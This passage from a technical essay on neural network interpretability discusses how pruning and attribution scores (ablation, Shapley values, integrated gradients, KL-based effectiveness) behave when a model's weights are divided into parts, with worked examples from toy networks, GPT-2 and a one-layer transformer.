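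The last term, pᵀHq, is the cross term, which depends on both parts. For the two halves of w, it is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Adding the halves' second-order scores leaves this term out, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 4. Adding their ablation effects gives 3 + 3 = 6, which is 2 too high because the quadratic term has a minus sign in the ablation effect. The four quarters form six pairs, each with a cross term of 0.5, for a total of 3. Their second-order scores therefore add up to 1, which is 3 too low, and their ablation effects add up to 7, which is 3 too high.

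Pruning research has dealt with these terms since its early days. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, scored each weight u in a digit recognizer by ½hu², where h is the second derivative for that weight. They left out the cross terms because the full Hessian of their network of roughly 2,600 parameters had about 6.5 million entries. Then they compared the summed scores of the deleted weights with the actual rise in error. The two agreed until about 800 weights were gone, roughly 30% of the total, and then they diverged. Deleting 800 weights involves 800 individual scores but 319,600 pairs, so even small cross terms can add up to a lot. (The researchers also blamed effects beyond second order, which grow once larger weights start to go.)

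*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) used all the second derivatives and reported that the diagonal method often removes the wrong weights. Its method also adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes how, in a layer of neurons, this adjustment passes a deleted input's contribution to remaining inputs that correlate with it.

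But the method still picks weights to remove one at a time. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) choose the whole set together, so that the effects of the removals cancel as far as possible. When the cross term of two weights is negative, removing both does less damage than the sum of their separate scores. The algorithm starts from a candidate set and keeps swapping weights in and out as long as the estimated loss falls by enough. A weight has no fixed score, because the damage from removing it depends on which other weights are removed.

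### Interactions between attention heads

Ablating heads singly or in groups is also a choice about how to divide the model, and in language models it can change the conclusion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences with the right person's name. Three heads write the name. When all three are ablated, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, originally 2.57, changes by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

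Gong and colleagues extend the cross term to functions of any shape. The interaction of two parts is their joint effect minus their two separate effects. The interaction of three parts is their joint effect minus their separate effects and pairwise interactions, and larger sets follow the same pattern. The effect of removing any set of parts is exactly the sum of the interactions within it, counting single effects as interactions of order one.

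They also prove that a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can be identical for a dormant backup and a useless head, so no score built from these measurements can separate the two. They instead measure how much a head's ablation effect grows once the three main heads are removed. If we pick one known backup and one other head at random, this growth ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best score from the intact model.

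The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, ablating a group of attention heads together with a group of MLP neurons had about 24% less effect than the sum of the two separate ablations. The paper interprets this shortfall as redundancy, but *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats the opposite result, a joint effect far above the sum, as the sign of redundancy.

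At one extreme, either of two parts can do a job alone. Removing one then has no effect and removing both destroys the result, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. At the other extreme, the job needs both parts, so removing either one destroys the result and the joint effect is only half the sum. A joint effect smaller than the sum may therefore come from parts that work in a chain, with no backup among them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found this pattern in the name circuit, where interactions were negative for all 36 pairings of certain later heads with the earlier heads that supply their positional information.

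Single-head scores can miss most of an effect that is spread across many heads. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined image questions in which a model's stored knowledge conflicts with the picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, removing just one of the heads was never enough. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, so an analyst can't assume that heads interact to the same degree in every model.

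### Which scores are additive under every split

Whether a score is additive depends on which splits we allow. If each entry must stay whole and belong to one part, any score that sums a separate number for each entry is additive, including summed magnitude and the sum of squared entries.

The sum of squares also stays the same under some overlapping divisions. For the 2 by 2 matrix of 2s, the four entries contribute 4 each, the two rows contribute 8 each, and the single singular direction contributes 16. The total is 16 every time because the parts in each division are perpendicular to one another, so the Pythagorean theorem applies. If the parts are not perpendicular, the total can change. For example, splitting the entry 3 into 5 and −2 raises the sum of squares from 9 to 29 and the summed magnitude from 3 to 7.

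Suppose we want a continuous score that is additive under every split, overlapping or not. Any matrix A of the right shape can be a part, since W − A supplies the rest of the weights. So the condition is S(A + B) = S(A) + S(B) for all matrices A and B, and it leaves only one kind of score:

1. Setting both matrices to zero gives S(0) = 2S(0), so S(0) = 0. Since A + (−A) = 0, it follows that S(−A) = −S(A).
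2. Adding n copies of A gives S(nA) = nS(A). Applying this to A/n gives S(A/n) = S(A)/n. Together with step 1, this means S(rA) = rS(A) for every fraction r.
3. Every real number is a limit of fractions, so by continuity S(rA) = rS(A) for every real r.
4. Let Eᵢⱼ be the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j and zeros elsewhere. Then A is the sum of the terms AᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, and S(A) is the sum of AᵢⱼS(Eᵢⱼ).

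If we write Cᵢⱼ for S(Eᵢⱼ), then S(A) = Σ CᵢⱼAᵢⱼ, so the score is the sum of the part's entries, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. The coefficients can depend on the network and the data, but not on the part or on how the analyst divided the rest.

The Taylor score has this form with the gradient as C, and the path-averaged score has it with the average gradient as C. The ablation effect has this form only if f changes linearly as weights are removed, which is rare in a neural network.

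The proof also shows that an additive score that is never negative must be zero for every part, since S(−A) = −S(A). Effectiveness is a KL divergence, so it is never negative and cannot be additive under every split. An additive score of zero doesn't show that a part is irrelevant, since the part may contain large positive and negative contributions that cancel.

### The price of additivity is cancellation

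An additive score gives the same matrix the same score, whatever else is on the list. It doesn't restrict which matrices the analyst may put on the list. Writing a matrix as its rows in brackets, the 2 by 2 identity matrix can be split like this for any number t:

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, −t], [0, 0]] + [[0, t], [0, 1]].

Both parts have rank one. The first part adds x₁ − tx₂ to the first output. The second part adds tx₂ to the first output and x₂ to the second output. At t = 0 these are the two diagonal entries of the identity. Each part has size √(1 + t²). At t = 1,000 that is about 1,000, and almost all of it cancels when the parts are added together.

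Under an additive score, the two parts score C₁₁ − tC₁₂ and C₂₂ + tC₁₂. Unless C₁₂ is zero, the analyst can give the first part any score by choosing t. For example, with C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, both parts score 1 when t = 0, but they score −49 and 51 when t = 100. The total is 2 in both cases, but at t = 100 the first part appears very harmful instead of mildly useful, and the second appears indispensable.

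Ablation does not avoid this problem, because removing either part leaves the other's large term uncancelled. The removal would really damage the network, but the damage would come from the analyst's choice of t.

Kim's Theorem 3 gives the general result for rank-one parts. When a matrix M of rank r ≥ 2 is written as a sum of r rank-one parts, the size of a single part can be any value from σᵣ upward, depending on the decomposition. Here σᵣ is the smallest nonzero singular value of M. What remains after deleting the part can also be arbitrarily large.

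The lower limit follows from a standard fact about low-rank approximation, which is that every matrix of rank r − 1 is at least σᵣ away from M. Deleting one of r rank-one parts leaves a matrix of that rank. The deleted part is the difference between this matrix and M, so its size must be at least σᵣ. Kim proves the limit differently, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The identity matrix has σ₂ = 1, and the parts above have exactly that size at t = 0.

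The lower limit disappears when there are more parts than the rank requires, because an analyst can split off an arbitrarily small fraction of any part, such as a thousandth, and keep the remainder as another part. Decompositions that allow extra rank-one parts, such as the one by Bushnaq and colleagues, therefore need another rule to exclude both trivial pieces and huge ones that cancel.

Perpendicular parts can't cancel in this way. Their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the matrix, so no part can be larger than the matrix. But requiring parts to be perpendicular excludes any mechanisms that overlap.

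### Shapley values depend on the list of players

Cross terms can also be divided among the parts. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this by adding the parts one at a time. A part's contribution in a given order is the change in f when it is added, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. The values always add up to the total change in f. Computing them exactly takes exponentially many terms, so people usually estimate them from samples, as *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) notes.

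The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, one of which is misleadingly called "additivity". This axiom requires that when two cost functions are added, each player's shares are added too. It places no condition on what happens when two players merge.

Splitting one part can change another part's Shapley value if the function has third-order interactions, but not if f(w) = w². For example, if w = 2 is split into two equal halves under f(w) = w², each half scores 1 on its own and receives half of the cross term of 2, so its value is 2. Dividing one half further leaves the other's value at 2.

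Suppose f(w) = w³ and we split the weight w = 2 into two parts of size 1. Each part contributes 1³ − 0 = 1 if we add it first and 2³ − 1³ = 7 if we add it second. Its Shapley value is the average, 4.

If we now split only the other part, into two pieces of size 0.5, our part is equally likely to join first, second or third. If it joins second, the weight goes from 0.5 to 1.5 and f rises by 3.375 − 0.125 = 3.25. Joining first or third raises f by 1 or 7 respectively, so our part's Shapley value is (1 + 3.25 + 7)/3 = 3.75. Dividing the other part into m equal pieces gives 3.5 + 1/(2m), which approaches 3.5 as m grows.

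The part we followed stays the same size, and the rest of the weight always adds up to 1. Splitting the other part raises its total value from 4 to 4.25, or 2.125 for each of the two pieces. An analyst who computes Shapley values for attention heads should expect similar changes after listing an MLP layer as thousands of separate neurons.

### A rule that survives relabeling

Economists met the same problem when dividing the costs of a shared process among products. In *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Samet and Tauman (1982) consider a producer of red and blue cars. If the cost depends only on the total number of cars, then red and blue cars should have the same price, and that price should stay the same if the producer lists them all simply as cars. They call this the consistency axiom. Shapley values can violate it, as the cubic example shows.

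Samet and Tauman combine consistency with four other axioms:

- Changing the units, for example from kilograms to tons, changes the prices only by the matching factor.
- If the cost is a sum of two costs, such as labor and materials, each price is the sum of the two corresponding prices.
- If producing more of any product never lowers the cost, no price is negative.
- The prices times the quantities add up to the total cost.

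Only one rule, Aumann–Shapley pricing, satisfies all five. It increases all the quantities together, in fixed proportions, from zero to their final amounts, and sets each product's price to its average marginal cost along the way. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, proved that only one procedure satisfies a set of desirable properties, and Mirman and Tauman reached the result independently in the same year. According to Samet and Tauman, Cornell University used the rule for its internal telephone bills.

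To apply it to weights, treat each part Pᵢ as a product with a quantity xᵢ between 0 and 1. The cost is the change in f when the weights go from zero to x₁P₁ + x₂P₂ + …. Increasing all the quantities together takes the weights along tW, where t goes from 0 to 1. Since the parts always add up to W, this path is the same for every division. The score of a part is then

S(P) = Σ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ, where C = ∫₀¹ ∇f(tW) dt.

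This is the path-averaged score from the table. For w³ at w = 2, the gradient along the path is 12t², which averages 4. A part of size 1 therefore scores 4 no matter how finely we divide the rest.

Many more rules qualify if prices don't have to cover the total cost. Samet and Tauman prove that each one averages the marginal costs along the same path, though it may give some stages more weight than others. Putting all the weight at t = 1 gives marginal cost pricing, which corresponds to the Taylor score. The Taylor score therefore also passes the consistency test, but its values need not add up to the right total.

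It isn't enough either for the scores to add up to the right total, because a part's score can still change when a different part is split. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide each small change in the output among the inputs. One of them, IDGI, divides it in proportion to squared gradients. Suppose we apply that rule to parts of a weight w = 2 when the output is w itself. Two halves score 1 each. If we split the second half in two, the two small pieces score 1/3 each and the first half's score rises to 4/3, so the total is still 2.

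### Integrated gradients

In machine learning, the Aumann–Shapley rule is better known as integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan developed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to attribute a network's prediction to its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The method averages each input's gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual values, then multiplies that average by the change in the input. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output at the baseline and its output at the actual values, a property called completeness.

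A function with a flat region shows why the average matters. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a score based on the gradient there is also zero. Integrated gradients includes the slope between 0 and 1, so it gives the input a score of 1.

Replacing the inputs with weights gives exactly the score S(P) above. Computing it takes a modest amount of computation, since Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 evaluations of the network per input, and one average gradient is enough to score every part in every decomposition.

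With zero weights as the baseline, the method also gives each whole factor the same score after paired matrices are reparameterized. In the two-weight network with output b·a, where a = 2 and b = 3, both weights score 3. They still score 3 after we change a to 0.2 and b to 30. The factor scores also stay the same under mixing by an invertible matrix G, because G maps the straight path for one set of weights to the straight path for the other, and the two networks compute the same function at corresponding points on these paths.

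### Choosing a baseline and a path

The parts' scores add up to f(W) − f(W₀), where W₀ is the baseline. For w² at w = 2, a baseline of 0 gives a total of 4, a baseline of 1 gives 3, and a baseline of −2 gives 0. With a nonzero baseline, the parts themselves must add up to W − W₀ instead of W. A nonzero baseline is useful for studying fine-tuning, where the original model is a natural baseline and the analyst wants to divide the change in the weights. For a model trained from scratch, zero is the obvious choice, but it means averaging gradients over scaled-down copies of the network that training never produced.

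The scores depend on the path even when both ends stay fixed. In the network with output b·a, shrinking both weights together gives each a score of 3. Shrinking a to zero first takes the output from 6 to 0, so a scores 6 and b scores 0. Shrinking b first reverses these scores, and all three paths satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two variables with identical roles and values. Averaging over several paths allows other symmetric rules, including the Shapley value, which averages over the paths that change one variable at a time. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) shows that the straight-line rule and Shapley agree when a function is linear in each variable separately, such as b·a. For other functions they can differ widely. For example, when f is the smaller of x₁ and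 x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the straight line gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between these answers is somewhat subjective.

The straight path has a drawback specific to weights. In a ReLU network without biases, it gives every layer the same total score, whatever the layer does. Multiplying any one layer's weights by a positive number s multiplies the output by s, so at every point on the path, multiplying each weight in a layer by its gradient and summing the results gives the same number for every layer. The scores can compare parts within a layer of such a network, but comparing whole layers is meaningless.

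Normalization causes a more serious failure. Kim notes that rescaling a block of weights that feeds directly into certain normalized units leaves the function unchanged. If an analyst shrinks only that block toward zero, the output stays the same until the block reaches zero, so the integrated gradient for the whole block is zero even if deleting it would ruin the network. Completeness fails because the function jumps at the end of the path. Real normalization layers add a small constant that smooths the jump, but nearly all the change still happens very close to zero, where a few dozen evenly spaced steps can miss it.

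Some pruning methods give each part its own path. *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) shrinks one neuron's weights toward zero while keeping the rest of the network intact, and adds up the size of the weights times the size of the gradient at each step. After pruning by this score removed 90% of the parameters of ResNet-56, an image classifier, the network still had 85.4% accuracy without retraining. Pruning by weight size, by gradient size or by their product at the starting point left it at 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

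But using a separate path for each neuron makes the score depend on the division again. With signed gradients, integrating along a part's own path gives exactly its ablation effect, so the totals in the one-weight example are 4, 6 and 7. Using absolute values instead doesn't make the scores additive. Yvinec and colleagues recompute the scores of all the remaining neurons in a layer after each removal, because deleting one neuron changes the gradients of the others.

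## Local scores, end-to-end scores, and whether a weight helps or harms

Ablation and integrated gradients both measure a part's effect on the network's output, but many common scores use only local information. An analyst can score a virtual weight by its size alone, by how much it contributes to the unit it feeds, by how far it shifts the network's predictions, or by whether it brings those predictions closer to the truth. Each score usually takes more compute than the one before it and corrects some of the earlier score's errors.

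### How much reaches the next unit

Raw magnitude can be computed without data, but it doesn't show whether a connection is ever used. A connection between two units that are never active together can be large and still do nothing. Turner and colleagues point out that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, went unused across millions of tokens for this reason.

One correction is to multiply the weight by the activity that passes through it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does this for transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using many units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. The contribution of one feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a number that is fixed for the pair, their virtual weight. Averaging this contribution over the data, and counting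 only positions where the later feature is active, gives the expected residual attribution (ERA). If w is the virtual weight, s the activation of the source and t the activation of the target, then

ERA = w · E[s when t > 0, otherwise 0].

The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more influence to positions where the target is strongly active:

TWERA = w · E[s·t] / E[t].

Suppose a target is active at 10% of positions, with strength 5 at half of them and 0.2 at the other half. Three sources feed it, and each has activation 2 when active. Source A is never active where the target is, B is active exactly where the target is weak, and C is active exactly where the target is strong.

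| Source | Virtual weight | Magnitude | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.92 |

Each score puts a different source first.

There are two possible reasons for A's zero. A may occur only in text where the target would have been off anyway, in which case the weight is irrelevant. Or A's input of −8 may keep the target off where it would otherwise have fired, in which case A may matter more than B and C together. ERA and TWERA are zero in both cases because a target that is off contributes nothing to either average.

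Neither score measures the connection's effect beyond the target. A connection can score well on both even if the target affects nothing later in the network, or if other connections cancel its effect.

### Interference weights

Large virtual weights with no useful effect are common because networks store more features than they have dimensions. Suppose a network has to copy three features to three outputs through a layer that holds only two numbers. It can represent the features as three directions 120 degrees apart. The virtual weights are then the cosines of the angles between these directions, so each feature has a weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each of the other two.

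Suppose each output also passes through a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, because the ReLU sets the two values of −0.5 to 0. If the first two features are active with strength 1, their outputs should both be 1, but each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The negative weights are harmless in the first case and harmful in the second. They exist only because three directions can't be perpendicular in two dimensions.

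Connections like these are called interference weights, and Olah and colleagues define them in two ways. The first definition is the difference between the observed virtual weights and ideal ones, which are roughly the weights the network would have if its features did not have to share dimensions. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if ablating it on its own does not raise the loss.

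The definitions agree on the three-feature example but can differ elsewhere. If a weight is 3 and its ideal value is 2, the first definition splits it into a useful 2 and an interfering 1. Under the second, the whole weight counts as real if keeping it at 3 is better than removing it.

Both require a lot of compute, since the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. The first requires fitting all the virtual weights at once, and the second requires one ablation per virtual weight.

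### Toy networks with a known answer

Olah and colleagues trained a network twice, from different random starts, to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. An analyst who can train a second network could use this difference to help tell real weights from interference, although interference becomes more structured when training runs to completion.

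In that network, the real weights are mostly larger than the interference. The second toy network is harder and more realistic. It has 128 input features, a 16-dimensional bottleneck and 128 outputs, and is trained to approximate ReLU(Ax − 0.1). The matrix A is zero except in eight 16-by-16 blocks, where a tenth of the entries are nonzero, so about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are real. After training, the virtual weights for real and absent connections overlap in size, so no cutoff on magnitude separates them.

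On this network, Olah and colleagues compared four scores that take little compute: raw weight, ERA, TWERA and how often source and target are active together. They counted a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then checked how many real weights they could find with each score and how many false ones came with them. The results looked much more promising when they credited each real weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, because the weights the scores missed tended to affect it less. They describe all of this as preliminary and have low confidence in it.

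Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, repeated the experiment, except that they fixed the matrix leading into the bottleneck instead of training it. They also tested two more scoring methods, one that averages gradients along a path, as in integrated gradients, and one that learns the scores. At each step, the learning method picks a random number k, approximately keeps the k highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to lower the resulting loss. Both methods were far better at finding the real connections than the four scores that take little compute. When the target was instead the effect of a single ablation on the loss, both were almost as accurate as measuring that effect directly.

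### The six families of virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues moved from toy networks to a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary is 4,096 tokens and its context window is 1,024 tokens. They left out normalization layers so every direct path through the network is an exact product of matrices.

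They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 transcoder features because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder only approximates the MLP, so they added its error back at every position. This keeps the outputs exact, but no score covers the part of the MLP's computation that is in the error.

The rewritten model connects four kinds of units: tokens, positions, features and logits. A logit is the number a network assigns to a possible next token before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The tokens and positions make up 5,120 inputs. The counts below follow from these dimensions and add up to 331,350,016.

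| Family | What each weight connects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → Logits | An input to a logit, directly | 20,971,520 |
| Tokens → OV → Logits | An input to a logit, through one head | 83,886,080 |
| Features → Logits | A feature to a logit | 16,777,216 |
| Tokens → Features | An input to a feature, directly | 20,971,520 |
| Tokens → OV → Features | An input to a feature, through one head | 83,886,080 |
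| QK | A pair of inputs to one head's attention score | 104,857,600 |

The original 2.9 million parameters determine all the virtual weights, so they cannot vary independently. Training can change one virtual weight only by changing the shared matrices that produce it, which also affects many others.

### Effect on the output distribution

Turner and colleagues estimate effectiveness, the KL divergence that results from removing a weight, without an ablation run for each weight. Let pₖ be the probability of token k, and aₖ the weight's contribution to that token's logit. Removing the weight subtracts aₖ from the logit, so the new probability is

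p′ₖ = pₖe^(−aₖ) / r, where r = Σ pₖe^(−aₖ).

The sum keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log(pₖ/p′ₖ) = aₖ + log r, and averaging over the original probabilities gives the exact divergence:

KL = Σ pₖaₖ + log r.

When the contributions are small, log r is approximately −Σ pₖaₖ + ½Varₚ(a), where Varₚ(a) is the variance of the contributions when token k has probability pₖ. The first term cancels, leaving

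KL ≈ ½Varₚ(a) = ½aᵀFa, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Turner and colleagues use the term "Fisher effectiveness" for the average of this estimate over the training text, because F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. It is zero for a weight that raises every logit equally, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change.

For a weight w that feeds one logit from a source with activation s, only one contribution is nonzero, and the formula becomes

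effectiveness ≈ ½w² · E[s²p(1 − p)],

where p is the probability of the token it feeds. The average doesn't involve w, so one pass over the text can collect it for every pair of units, with the multiplication by w² left until the end. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for tokens that the model considers almost impossible or almost certain, so a large push on either one counts for little.

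For a weight that feeds a feature, the analyst also has to work out how much the feature's activation would change. The features use a JumpReLU, which passes its input through unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The easy method freezes this on-off gate, so each feature stays on or off however its input changes.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and a feature's total input is −1, including −3 from one weight. With the gate frozen, the weight's computed effect is 0, but removing the weight would raise the input to 2 and turn the feature on with activation 2. Freezing the gate can also overstate a weight's effect. If the total input is 1.2 and one weight contributes 3, the computed effect is 3, but removing the weight would only lower the activation from 1.2 to 0. Turner and colleagues avoid both errors by subtracting the weight's contribution from the input and passing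 the result through the real JumpReLU.

This matters for inhibition, which is a large share of what the model does. The effectiveness scores of its negative weights add up to 1.59, about 30% of the total, and those of its positive weights add up to 3.62.

QK weights move attention. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to one position, and a QK weight adds 1 to that position's attention score. Removing the weight multiplies the position's share by e⁻¹ before the shares are rescaled to sum to 1, so its share falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The output changes only if that position supplies something different from the positions that gain attention. For these weights, Turner and colleagues do freeze the feature gates, so the score can still miss a change in attention that turns a feature on or off.

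### Effect on the loss

Helpfulness, the average rise in loss when a weight is ablated, has an exact formula for the three families that feed logits. The loss at a position is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator minus the correct token's logit. Removing a weight w with source activation s multiplies the denominator by

r = 1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)),

where p is again the probability of the token it feeds. If that token is wrong, the loss changes by log r, which is negative for a positive contribution, because removing the weight frees probability for other tokens. If the token is correct, the loss also rises by sw. Together,

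helpfulness = E[log r + sw·c],

where c is 1 when the weight feeds the correct token and 0 otherwise.

This formula has a close relationship with the exact KL divergence, which for one logit is log r + swp. Subtracting one from the other gives

helpfulness = E[KL] + w · E[s(c − p)].

The last average is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to w. If each virtual weight could be trained separately until its gradient was zero, helpfulness would equal the KL divergence, and no weight that feeds a logit could be harmful on the training data. Some weights are harmful because the model can't adjust them separately. Unfinished training could also contribute, since the loss was still falling when Turner and colleagues stopped.

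Weights that feed features or attention scores have no such formula, so measuring how much they help requires ablation runs on a lot of text. A single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average effect can be tiny compared with how much the effect varies between tokens. Turner and colleagues measured a random sample of weights from all six families over a billion tokens each.

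### From "IN" to "utions"

In one of their examples, the tokenizer splits the word ACETYLCHOLINE so that "IN" comes just before the final "E". The model correctly predicts "E", but none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. All three give "E" a fairly high score, and its total is the highest.

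The largest direct connection from "IN", though, is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

Some invented numbers show how the formulas deal with this. Suppose the weight from "IN" to "utions" is 2, but the other paths leave "utions" with a probability of only 0.00004. Suppose also that the weight from "IN" to "E" is 1 and that "E" has a probability of 0.2. At positions where the current token is "IN", the estimated effectiveness is

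- "utions": ½ × 2² × 0.00004 = 0.00008
- "E": ½ × 1² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08

The smaller weight is a thousand times as effective, which is roughly the gap in the real model too.

"utions" is never the correct token, so its helpfulness is log(1 − 0.00004 × (1 − e⁻²)), or about −0.000035. The helpfulness of "E" depends on how often it follows "IN". The log r term is −0.135, and the helpfulness gains 1, before averaging, each time "E" is correct. If "E" follows 20% of the time, the helpfulness is 0.2 − 0.135 = 0.065. If it follows 10% of the time, the helpfulness is −0.035. The effectiveness is 0.08 in both cases.

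When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other capitalized endings. "T" is a more common continuation of "IN" than "E" is.

### What the tiny model contains

Sorting by effectiveness doesn't always make much difference. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest virtual weights already lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the list, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

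For the line-break feature with the helpful negative inputs, the largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, with one falling by about 0.99 when the other rises by 1. The size of the direct inputs therefore misleadingly suggests that the feature tracks how far along the text is. The most effective direct inputs come from line breaks and other whitespace. Attention detects that the text is code, and these direct inputs limit the feature to line breaks.

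For the "IN" weights, the median virtual weight is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 1/10,000 of the maximum. The distribution has no gap that would naturally separate real weights from noise.

To compare effectiveness with helpfulness across the whole model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights, with extra samples from both ends of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the ranking, but all the sampled weights at the top were helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A similar gap in raw magnitude appeared in only some families.

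Training can explain this pattern. A harmful weight with a large effect on the predictions raises the loss a lot, so there is a strong gradient for removing it, even if that makes other weights somewhat less useful, whereas a harmful weight with a tiny effect produces almost no gradient.

Pruning the least effective weights increases the loss slowly at first. On text not used for scoring, removing 45% of all weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, compared with 0.011 for 70% and 0.070 for 85%. Removing 99% left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, but performance was much worse. Within each family, ranking weights by effectiveness also worked better than ranking them by raw magnitude, except among the negative weights from features to logits.

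Helpfulness takes too much computation to use as a pruning score for the whole model, so Turner and colleagues used a random sample of 7,765 weights to estimate what it could achieve. About 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and 12.7% had no effect at all. Many of the positive values were too small to distinguish from zero, but even without those, tens of percent of the weights were helpful.

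A less strict standard is to keep most of the total benefit. In the sample, the top 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the sum of all positive helpfulness values, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. In the full model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. Nobody has built either reduced model, and the estimates assume that the separate effects add up. Even the smaller one would have nearly three times as many weights as the original model has parameters.

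### When later layers push back

In a one-layer transformer, little computation happens between a weight and the output, but in deeper models, later layers can cancel much of an earlier part's effect, so local and end-to-end scores can differ widely.

In GPT-2 small, removing the name circuit's three main heads barely lowers the model's preference for the right name. Gong and colleagues also measured each head's direct contribution to that preference, ignoring how later layers respond. The three heads directly contributed 2.52, nearly as much as the full preference of 2.57.

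The contributions of the other heads explain the difference. After the ablation, the contribution of the known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The total contribution of the remaining 133 heads to the right name had been negative, at −0.77, and it rose to +0.39. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the known backups, largely because their total contribution was no longer negative.

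In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of opposition is always present and that ablation merely releases it. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much later units contributed. On their scale, λ = 1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is halfway between its values for a true statement and the matching false one, and −1 is its value for the other statement in that pair.

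For signal strengths λ between −1 and 1, the contribution of most later units followed a straight line, own + γλ. A unit with a negative γ opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The researchers had selected units whose weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common among other units.

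The direct contribution and the ablation effect are both correct measures of different things. The direct contribution is what a part adds while the network is working normally, and an analyst may need it to explain a prediction. The ablation effect is what the network loses after the part is removed and everything downstream has responded, so an analyst who wants to delete the part needs it.

The same scale shows that setting a part to zero is not necessarily neutral. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Setting it to 4, the average, would remove the difference between them, but setting it to 0 corresponds to λ = −4 on the true statement, well past the value for the false one. Deleting a weight can have the same effect because it removes the weight's average contribution along with the part that varies.

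A local measurement can still help find these interactions. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to compare the direction each main neuron writes with the direction each later unit reads. The closer the match, the steeper the line tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across all four models. The match doesn't predict the sign of the slope, so ablation is still needed to tell whether a unit opposes or reinforces the signal.

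### The sign depends on the division

Measuring at the output corrects for connections that never affect it, but the scores still depend on how the analyst divides the weights into parts. That choice can even determine whether a part counts as helpful or harmful.

Suppose a network outputs the sum of the two entries in a tile, and the loss is the squared distance from a target. The last three columns show how the loss changes after each removal, so a positive number means the removed part helped.

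| Tile | Target | Remove first entry | Remove second entry | Remove tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 2 | +2 | −0.25 | +3.75 |
| 3 and −2.5 | 0 | +6 | +8.75 | −0.25 |

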